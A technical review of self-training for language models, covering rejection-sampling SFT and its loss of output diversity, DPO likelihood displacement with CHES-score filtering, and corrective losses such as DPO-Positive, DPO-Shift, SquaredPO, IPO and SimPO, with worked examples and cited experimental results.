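Most developers do not train on everything the model writes. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes as a common way to build data for reasoning, the developer samples many solutions and trains only on the correct ones. The average update is then no longer zero. If the filter keeps answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the model learns to match

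$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,a(y')}.$$

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that the gradient from fine-tuning on the kept answers has the same form as in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for kept answers and 0 for discarded ones. A discarded answer, like any response outside the target set, loses probability only indirectly.

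The effect on variety depends on the filter. A pass/fail check multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by the same factor, so on average their proportions stay the same and only failing answers become less likely. But it leaves fewer samples to train on. If 5 of 20 answers pass, refitting the model perfectly to them removes, on average, a fifth of the variety among correct answers in each round, compared with a twentieth if all 20 pass.

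Ranking reduces diversity much more. Suppose four answers are equally likely and almost equally good, but the scorer slightly prefers answer A. If the developer keeps the best of every four samples, A is selected whenever it appears at least once, so its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.68 after one round and to 0.99 after two. Using more prompts or samples does not prevent this, because the scorer consistently prefers A, and even a tiny difference in score is enough to get it selected.

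*MusaCoder* (2026) describes training a model to write programs for graphics processors. In preliminary experiments, SFT on the single best verified program per prompt reduced the model's output entropy to about a tenth of its previous level. The developers then grouped the correct programs into clusters, kept 4 to 8 representatives per prompt, and sampled from them at random in each training pass.

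Filtering samples by the model's own confidence is also risky. When Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of the answers, the model retained 83.0% of its entropy per round, compared with 88.1% when they kept a random half. The test used a single seed, but the direction of the result is unsurprising because the filter trains the model on its most predictable answers.

### Filters that reward variety

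If selection can remove variety, it should also be able to protect it. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested a filter based on the text entropy rate, which estimates how much new information each word adds. For each word $i$, the estimator finds $\Lambda_i$, the length of the shortest stretch of text starting there that has not occurred earlier in the document. For $n$ words, the estimate is

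$$\hat{H}_K = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}.$$

In a document of 1,500 words, an average stretch of 3 words gives about 3.5 bits per word, and an average of 13 words gives about 0.8, so repetitive text scores low. The calculation requires only the text, not a language model.

Mitchell ran six rounds of SFT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own long documents. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents and then trained on 40 of them for three passes. One version chose the 40 at random, another chose those with the highest text entropy rate, and another chose those on which the model's next-token probabilities were most spread out.

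| After six rounds | Random choice | Model's own uncertainty | Text entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per word | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word sequences | baseline | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | baseline | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | baseline | −3% | −19% |

The text filter clearly reduced repetition compared with random choice, but it did not stop the decline. The documents it picked from the starting model's output had averaged 3.98 bits per word. The filter based on the model's uncertainty had no significant effect on the three word-level measures. After one round the model was almost equally certain about every document, so ranking by uncertainty was close to random choice. A filter that removed documents with many repeated four-word sequences was also no better than random choice.

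The entropy filter can keep text from looping, but its benefit was limited to wording. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 72.9% to about 65% whichever way Mitchell chose the documents.

Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *FORMAL DISCO*, report that variety increased over rounds of SFT. Their system writes programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications, and a verifier checks the proofs. The initial training data came from Claude models. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in rounds on a growing collection of Claude's output and Qwen's own.

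Each round of training used only the rarest third of the successful examples. For a feature such as the arrangement of loops, a program's rarity is $-\ln P(v)$, where $P(v)$ is the share of programs in the collection with the same value $v$. A loop pattern found in half the programs scores 0.69, and one found in 1% scores 4.6. The average score over the collection is the feature's entropy. The ranking used each program's highest score across four features.

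The entropy of all four features tended to rise each round. By the last round, Qwen's programs were more varied than Claude's initial ones on every feature in all three programming languages, except proof size in one language. Qwen also succeeded more often at writing and repairing programs, so the added variety did not come from broken code.

This is good evidence that SFT on a model's own samples need not make its outputs less varied when selection rewards variety. It is weaker evidence about how much the ranking contributed, because no ablation replaced the ranking with a random choice of successful programs. The gain was also uneven, since Qwen's programs remained less varied than Claude's and human-written ones in the structure of their logical annotations, which the ranking did not reward.

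Variety in subject matter depended on outside text, because the system seeds each new program with a random project description from GitHub. When Poesia and colleagues removed these descriptions from a version that used Claude, the number of different subject words in 128 programs fell from 555 to 151, and the programs shifted to textbook exercises such as stacks and search trees.

### Whether human data prevents the decline

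Human answers can stop the loss of variety in the idealised refit, because they bring back answers that the model has lost. Gilestro derives the level at which variety settles when each round combines $n$ of the model's samples with $m$ real ones:

$$H_{\text{eq}} = H^* \cdot \frac{m(2n + m - 1)}{n + 2nm + m^2},$$

where $H^*$ is the variety of the real data. In the four-answer example with 20 own samples a round, one human answer per round holds variety at 0.49 and ten hold it at 0.71, close to the original 0.75. When human answers are a small minority, the ratio is close to $2m/(2m+1)$, which does not depend on $n$. The number of human answers per round then matters, and their share of the training set does not.

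Rare answers need far more data. An answer that makes up one in 10,000 human answers has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. The range of topics matters too, because human answers on one topic do little to preserve rare answers on another.

Seddik and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should be much scarcer than real data. This sounds stricter because they set a more demanding requirement: their bound keeps the model's probabilities close to those it first learned from real data, and a model can drift away from these without losing variety. The researchers also trained small GPT-2-type models on Shakespeare over successive generations. The models drifted steadily when they learned only from the previous generation's text and stayed stable when each training set included real text.

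Keeping old data also helps. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which adding each generation's text to the existing data, instead of replacing it, avoided collapse. Training on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool still led to slow degradation. Seddik and colleagues ran simulations with only 10 samples per generation. When they drew the samples from the real data and all earlier models, only one of 100 runs collapsed to a single answer within 500 generations. Drawing only from the last few models delayed this collapse but did not prevent it.

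In a real fine-tuning run, human data also changes what the model learns. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of Qwen's answers with reference answers from the question datasets, entropy rose by 31% per round instead of holding steady, and the model became underconfident. Reference answers are not samples from the model, so their average gradient is not zero, and training on them moves the model towards their distribution. They prevented the narrowing but are unlikely to preserve the starting model's behaviour.

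### When SFT is the safer choice

SFT can lower its loss only by making the target answers more probable on average, so it avoids the failure in the DPO example, where the loss improved while both answers became far less probable. This makes SFT the safer choice when the model already produces good answers fairly often and a reliable check can identify them. To limit narrowing, the developer should sample from the full distribution, keep several different good answers per prompt and train on each answer once. If the loop runs for many rounds, the developer should also keep some human data in every round.

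That safety depends entirely on the quality of the targets. SFT raises the probability of every token in a kept answer, including a mistake in the reasoning or an end-of-sequence token that comes too early. Discarding a bad answer does not directly teach the model to avoid it. If a good and a bad answer share an opening, training on the good one lowers the probability of the bad continuation at the point where they diverge. But if a bad answer opens in a way that no kept answer does, the training set has no example of how to continue correctly from that opening, and the model can still go wrong whenever it samples it.

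SFT on a model's own samples also provides no correct answers to imitate on problems the model never solves. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares several filters with equal amounts of training data. Among problems the starting model almost never solved, training on its own filtered samples added 0 to 2 solved problems per run, while training on an outside teacher's answers added 8 to 11. Every problem that the self-trained models newly solved on the first attempt was one the starting model could already solve given enough attempts. For problems the starting model can't solve even with many attempts, the developer needs good answers from another source. If the model often gives a particular bad answer, a loss that includes rejected responses can directly lower that answer's probability.

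## DPO, and why the preferred response can become less likely

When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the same update can also lower the probability of the preferred one. Both effects follow from the gradient of the loss.

### The gradient and its weight

For a single pair, let $m = \beta d(y_w) - \beta d(y_l)$ be the margin, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The slope of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities depend on the weights, and the chain rule gives

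$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Each training step moves the model's parameters against this gradient, combining a push that would raise the preferred response's log-probability with one that would lower the rejected response's. The same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, scales both pushes. It shrinks as the margin $m$ grows and approaches $\beta$ when $m$ is large and negative.

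Suppose a model stored a separate logit $z$ for each possible answer to a prompt. An answer's log-probability is its logit minus $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, a term common to all answers. The common term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. A DPO step therefore raises the preferred answer's logit by some small amount $\delta$, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves the others alone. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by about

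$$\delta\,(1 - \pi_w + \pi_l),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. This is always positive, so the preferred answer always gains.

The DPO loss does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* identifies solutions that put almost no probability on the preferred responses, and these exist even when each response has its own logit. A larger $\beta$ can change how fast training approaches such a solution, but it does not rule the solution out. Gradient descent on a single pair stays away from these solutions when the logits are separate, but it may not when the responses share weights.

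### One number shared by three answers

A language model's logits all depend on the same hidden vector, which the network computes from the prompt and any preceding text. Each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own output vector, so a change in the hidden vector moves every logit at once.

In a simple example, there are three one-token answers and each vector is a single number. The output vectors are fixed at 1, 0 and 2, and the hidden value rises from 1 to 2.

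| | output vector | logit before | probability before | logit after | probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.117 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Third answer | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 4 | 0.867 |

The preferred answer's logit exceeds the rejected answer's by the hidden value, so DPO raises the hidden value. The log of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises from 1 to 2, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644. But the third answer's logit rises twice as fast as the preferred answer's, and both the preferred and rejected answers lose probability to it.

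This result depends on the output vectors being fixed. If they learned at the same rate as the hidden value, they would push the preferred answer up, just as separate logits do. At the start of this example, they would push it up by 0.85 per unit of step while the hidden value pushed it down by 0.58, so the preferred answer would initially become more likely. Whether displacement occurs therefore depends on which push is larger, which varies with the model and the pair.

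### Similar answers as a cause

By 2024 several groups had noticed that both responses often lose probability during DPO, and had blamed small models, long responses or the preceding SFT. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, removed most of these complications. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model replied with a single token. They gave each model one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained it by DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. They chose the tokens themselves rather than sampling them from the model. The figures below are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

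| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but the responses that gained were harmless variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, rose sharply.

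Their theory explains the difference. A token gains most if its output vector has a large inner product with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In the three-answer example, this product is 2 for the third answer and only 1 for the preferred one. Output vectors often encode meaning, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what the two words share. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusal or denial, and "Yes" can lie further along it than "No".

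For longer responses, the same question can be put in terms of gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small DPO step on one pair, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The preferred response loses probability whenever the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. In the three-answer example, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 0.33 and the inner product is 0.91. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced the term gradient entanglement for this coupling and derived similar conditions for several margin-based losses, so the problem is not specific to DPO.

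Positive inner products are common in practice. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed them for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of many models' answers ranked by GPT-4, and found that 71.4% were positive. For those pairs, the part of the update that makes the rejected response less likely also makes the preferred one less likely, though not always by enough to outweigh the part that makes the preferred one more likely.

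Computing gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper predictor, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors that the model produces along each response. It has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients and the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall. The developer needs only one pass over the data, without any training.

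The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models tested, the higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell. In the lowest-scoring group, that likelihood rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden vectors, did not predict the fall.

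In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. Hidden vectors of different responses mostly have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Filtering by the raw score therefore also selects by length, and Razin and colleagues filtered by a length-normalised version instead.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

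The most worrying result comes from training models on their own samples. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, before training each model on its own answers. A judge model labeled each answer as refusing or complying. The researchers always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied, and they used a reward model to choose when both answers had the same label.

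Both models already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. No pair ranked compliance above refusal. DPO still lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

Pairs of two refusals tended to have high CHES scores, as did pairs of two compliant answers. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised it instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again beyond that, so effective filtering meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs.

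The experiment also included a dataset that paired one refusal with one compliant answer for each prompt, written by various other models and labelled by people. DPO on these pairs raised the preferred responses' log-probabilities and did not reduce refusals. These pairs differed from the damaging ones in both the source of the text and the contrast within each pair. The results on the model's own filtered samples suggest that the contrast mattered more, since those samples came from the same model as the damaging pairs.

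### Probability squeezed onto likely tokens

Training a model to make an unlikely token less likely can also shift probability from other tokens to the most likely one, even without any training on the preferred response. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the last. The step lowers that token's logit by 0.99 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.90 and 0.09. The new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle token loses more than half its probability, although nothing in the data marked it as worse. The top token gains 0.056, which is more than five times the rejected token's original probability.

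Ren and Sutherland described this squeezing effect in 2024, using a simple classifier with fixed features. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same setting, in which training on the rejected response amounts to using a negative learning rate. It attributes the effect to errors that grow along sharply curved directions of the loss, and proposes an optimiser that avoids those directions.

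In the model with separate logits, the preferred answer's gradient exactly cancels this side effect. In a real pair of responses, it does so only through the first token where they differ. After that token, the responses have different preceding text, so no preferred token in the same context offsets the gradient that lowers the rejected token's probability.

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using fixed preference data. They tracked the tokens the model ranked highest at each position of the preferred response. Over eight passes of DPO, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Nearly every other response they tracked lost probability, including rephrasings of the preferred one. The lost probability went to the tokens the model already ranked highest, which do not necessarily form a good answer.

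The squeezing effect is strongest when the model would hardly ever write the rejected response. DPO's weight on such easy pairs should shrink once the margin is large. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that it often shrinks too little and leaves an oversized gradient from the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses less unlikely, so other responses lose probability more slowly. The drawback is that the model first learns to imitate bad answers.

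Pushing down rejected responses can also help. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO update into positive and negative parts. The negative part had no clear effect on the final model for familiar inputs, but it shaped the result later in training for unfamiliar ones. The analysis suggests this may be one reason DPO generalises better than SFT. If so, a remedy that weakens the negative part could also reduce DPO's benefit.

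### The "3D-properties" and their limits

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three tendencies whose names begin with D. The probability of the rejected response drops drastically, the training degrades into mere suppression of rejected responses, and probability disperses onto responses that appear nowhere in the data. Their argument rests on the slopes of the loss with respect to the two probabilities $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

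$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}.$$

If the preferred response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, $\pi_l$, is 100 times as steep as the slope with respect to the preferred one's. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the slope for the rejected response grows without limit if $\beta < 1$, and the slope for the preferred response approaches zero.

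This ratio overstates the imbalance. The two slopes are equal in size when taken with respect to the log-probabilities, as the gradient formula above shows. Yan and colleagues themselves find that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale. The slope for a rare response is steep mainly because a change of 0.001 is enormous for a response with a probability of 0.001. The argument is still right that there is an asymmetry, since a log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero.

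Yan and colleagues then trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The preferred responses became more likely at first but later became less likely, and the lost probability went to the two unseen responses. The effect was mild when preferred and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, which imitates training on the model's own samples. In that case, the best response peaked at about 0.6. The effect was worse when the starting probabilities were 0.02, which imitates training on outside text.

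### Whether own samples raise the risk

The squeezing and similarity explanations lead to opposite predictions about training on a model's own samples. These samples are usually fairly likely under the model, so pushing one down causes less squeezing. But two samples from the same model are often similar, and training on similar pairs causes more displacement.

Yan and colleagues compared the sources on mathematics problems. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Baichuan2-33B and had GPT-4 pick the best and the worst, which gave 5,826 pairs. In other runs, they replaced the preferred response with the dataset's written solution, replaced the rejected response with a sample from the weaker Qwen1.5-7B, or made both replacements. The table gives average log-probabilities per token before and after DPO, and the share of test answers with full marks. The starting model scored 44.5%.

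| Preferred / rejected | Preferred response | Rejected response | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own / own | −0.3603 → −0.3629 | −0.3634 → −0.3670 | 47.5% |
| Written / own | −1.4314 → −1.2734 | −0.3525 → −0.4254 | 44.2% |
| Own / Qwen | −0.3460 → −0.3439 | −1.1204 → −1.4333 | 44.5% |
| Written / Qwen | −1.2838 → −1.2273 | −1.1451 → −1.2234 | 46.6% |

Only the pairs made entirely of the model's own samples caused displacement, and they gave the best score. The preferred solution's probability fell only slightly per token, but over 300 tokens this makes a solution less than half as likely as before. The fall did no harm because a correct solution can take many forms, and moving probability from one correct derivation to another does not lower accuracy.

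The lead over pairs made entirely of outside text is under one point on about 3,000 questions, too small to support a firm conclusion. A 13-billion-parameter model showed a wider gap, 37.1% against 26.8%, but the samples treated as its own came from the 33-billion-parameter model. Yan and colleagues justify this substitution by citing the models' shared training data and similar output probabilities.

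The refusal experiment also used the model's own samples but had the opposite outcome, probably because the responses in each pair differed less in quality. In the other experiment, GPT-4 chose the best and worst of eight solutions, and the researchers discarded problems whose solutions were all good or all bad. Most of the refusal pairs contained two acceptable answers. On current evidence, a model's own samples are safe for DPO when the two responses differ in the respect that matters, but risky when they differ only in wording.

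Displacement is also less dangerous when most nearby alternatives are good. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement there is frequently harmless. In a safety task, the main alternative to refusing may be complying. A developer who sees the preferred responses become less likely cannot tell from the log-probabilities which case applies, and needs to sample from the model and read what has replaced them.

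### Adding an SFT term

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

with $\gamma > 0$ and an average over the pairs. Razin and colleagues trace the idea to several papers from 2024, including *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang and colleagues. Unlike DPO's own push, the added one does not fade as the margin grows.

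The pair of responses from the opening section shows how this and other changes to the loss treat a drop in both probabilities. In outcome A the preferred response becomes more likely, and in outcome B both responses become less likely.

| Loss at β = 0.1 | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| DPO with SFT term, γ = 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.913 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
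| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | 0.324 | 0.356 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 1.05 | 0.303 | 0.275 |

In the refusal experiment, the SFT term kept refusal rates from falling, while filtering the pairs by CHES score raised them substantially. An SFT term also does not reliably stop a model from collapsing into one repeated token.

The drawback of adding the SFT term is that the two objectives can conflict. In the three-answer example, DPO raises the hidden value, while SFT on the preferred answer lowers it because the third answer is so strong. At the start of training, the SFT term stops the preferred answer from becoming less likely only if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.087, and at that value the two gradients cancel and the model learns nothing. With a larger $\gamma$, the preferred answer becomes more likely, but its margin over the rejected answer shrinks. A real network has billions of weights, so it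 can usually satisfy both objectives to some extent.

### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the preferred response only if it falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -d(y_w))\big]\Big).$$

The penalty is zero in outcome A and large in outcome B. Unlike an SFT term, it therefore does not keep raising the probability of a preferred response that has already become more likely. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ as well as $\beta$.

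*LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO-Positive helps only with pairs that differ by many edits. In the paper's experiments, DPO-Positive helped only slightly, and on one of the two tasks it lowered the score of a model trained on human-written pairs from 54.0% to 52.7%.

### DPO-Shift

Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$, usually a little below 1:

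$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - f\,\beta\, d(y_l)\big).$$

If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, the quantity inside $\sigma$ now shrinks, so the loss rises. Yang and colleagues prove that, after one step, the preferred response's log-probability differs from its value under DPO by $(1-f)$ times a quantity with the sign of the average weighted product $g_w \cdot g_l$. This product is usually positive, so the preferred response is usually more likely than it would be under DPO. The same calculation shows that the margin is then smaller.

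They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback, so the training responses came from other models. The perplexity of preferred test responses was 4.5 with $f = 0.95$ and 19.0 after DPO. The effect on answer quality was much smaller. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, Llama scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.44 with $f = 0.95$. Qwen scored 6.88 after DPO, 6.73 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.88 with $f = 0.95$. Values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.65 did worse than DPO on both models.

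Training can fail when the factor is above 1. With $f = 1.05$, Llama soon produced unreadable text. This may be because outcome B then has a lower loss than outcome A (see the table above), so the model can reduce its loss by making both responses ever less likely.

### Changing the penalty for drift

Work from 2026 looks for the cause in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty from which DPO is derived. This divergence is the average of $f(t) = t \log t$ over the responses, weighted by their reference probabilities, where $t$ is a response's current probability divided by its reference probability. $f$ is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37.

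Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that minimizing the DPO loss also solves a problem in which the penalty covers only responses in the training data. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best solution to that problem leaves every training response, including the preferred ones, at no more than 37% of its reference probability. Such a response very likely exists when the data contain two responses per prompt. To avoid this drop in probability, $f$ must have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant.

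They chose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1, and named the resulting loss SquaredPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right).$$

Here $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. As the preferred response becomes less likely, $t_w$ shrinks and the penalty for lowering its probability grows.

The test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fixed pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model.

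| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly avoided the damage from long training, but it hardly improved on the starting model. This may be because, in its formula, the preferred response's score peaks when its probability is $e$ (about 2.7) times the reference value, and beyond that point the loss pushes the probability back down. A factor of 2.7 is a very small change for a response of hundreds of tokens.

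Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. At least in this setting, a preferred response that loses probability early under DPO is therefore likely to lose more with further training on the same pairs.

Preferred responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, though less so than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. For example, if the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses fall to −1 and −2, the margin is $\beta$ under DPO and about $12\beta$ under SquaredPO. The loss can therefore still improve when both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected response falls further.

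### Alternating SFT and DPO

Parikh and colleagues switch between the two losses rather than adding them:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } t \text{ is even} \\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} & \text{if } t \text{ is odd,} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ counts either batches or whole passes through the data. The SFT steps pull the model back to human-written answers before the DPO steps can take it far away.

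LookAlike is a method for generating wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions. Given a typical student error, a 7-billion-parameter model must produce the wrong answer that error leads to. In a companion task, a model describes the error behind a given wrong answer. After every pass, the researchers drew new samples from the model in training, preferring outputs that exactly matched the human-written text and rejecting the rest. Without any stabilising measure, the descriptions grew longer over three passes and drifted away from the human style.

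| Method | Wrong answers that match | Errors judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| DPO | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| DPO with SFT term | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Alternating by batch | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| Alternating by pass | 51.6% | 56.6% |

Alternation gave the best results on both tasks, by a wide margin for the error descriptions. The model's own samples contributed little to this, since alternation by pass reached 51.4% and 57.0% when Parikh and colleagues built the pairs entirely from human-written options. The scores measure accuracy, not the preferred response's probability, so something other than reduced displacement may explain the gain.

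The method needs good target answers for the SFT steps, and generating fresh samples adds computing time. It also suits tasks with one short correct answer better than open-ended writing, where repeated SFT on a single target per prompt could make the model's outputs less varied.

### Reward distillation

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* replaces the instruction "rank this response higher" with a numerical target. The developer trains a separate reward model $r$ on the preference data and then fits the language model to the difference between its scores:

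$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \beta\big[d(y_1) - d(y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

If the reward model scores one response 1 point higher than the other and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss reaches zero at a log-ratio difference of 10. Training on that pair then stops increasing the difference, whereas DPO would continue to increase it.

A finite target does not by itself stop the preferred response from becoming less likely. Outcomes A and B both have a difference of 10, so both have a loss of zero. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* therefore adds a further penalty that grows when the model gives little probability to responses the reference model would produce. If the training responses come from the reference model, this penalty works much like SFT on both responses in each pair. It helps keep their probabilities from falling together, but it also makes the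 rejected response harder to suppress.

The experiments used fixed pairs of summaries, deliberately biased towards short or long ones. Distillation beat DPO when the data favoured short summaries but the final judge did not. An ensemble of five reward models with different length biases did particularly well in that case. The gain was small on ordinary helpfulness data, where the ensemble version beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons and DPO beat it in 64.2%.

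This method takes moderately more work than DPO. The developer has to train one or more reward models, but can score all the responses once, before training the language model, and the rest of the procedure is almost the same. The result also depends on the reward models' accuracy, since any error in their scores becomes part of the training target.

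## Choosing how far the loss pushes the two responses apart

Reward distillation sets a separate target for each pair, but the developer has to train a reward model to get it. Other preference losses either have a limit built into the formula or have no limit. They differ mainly in how hard they keep pushing once the preferred response is ahead.

### The force of each loss

To compare losses on a common scale, let $\Delta = d(y_w) - d(y_l)$ be the gap between the two log-ratios, so that DPO's margin is $\beta\Delta$. The force of a loss at a given gap is minus its slope there, so a positive force widens the gap and a negative force narrows it.

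DPO pushes the two responses apart with a force of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which shrinks as the gap $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero. *LSC-DPO* (2026) points out that the loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the gap at which the force fades.

*SLIME* (2026) recounts the objection that led Azar and colleagues to propose IPO in 2023. If the data always prefer one response to another, DPO's best-fitting reward difference is infinite, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model no longer restrains the training. Most datasets label each pair only once, so every preference in them looks certain. IPO replaces the logistic function with a squared distance from a fixed target:

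$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is a gap of 5.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use a hinge loss, which has no effect once the preferred response leads by a set amount $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

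The last term is SFT on a target answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, which is either human-written or the best of the model's own samples. This term replaces a reference model.

SimPO also drops the reference model, which saves memory. Simply deleting it from DPO would unbalance the two responses, according to *$\xi$-DPO* (2026), so SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length. It also subtracts a target margin $\gamma$:

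$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

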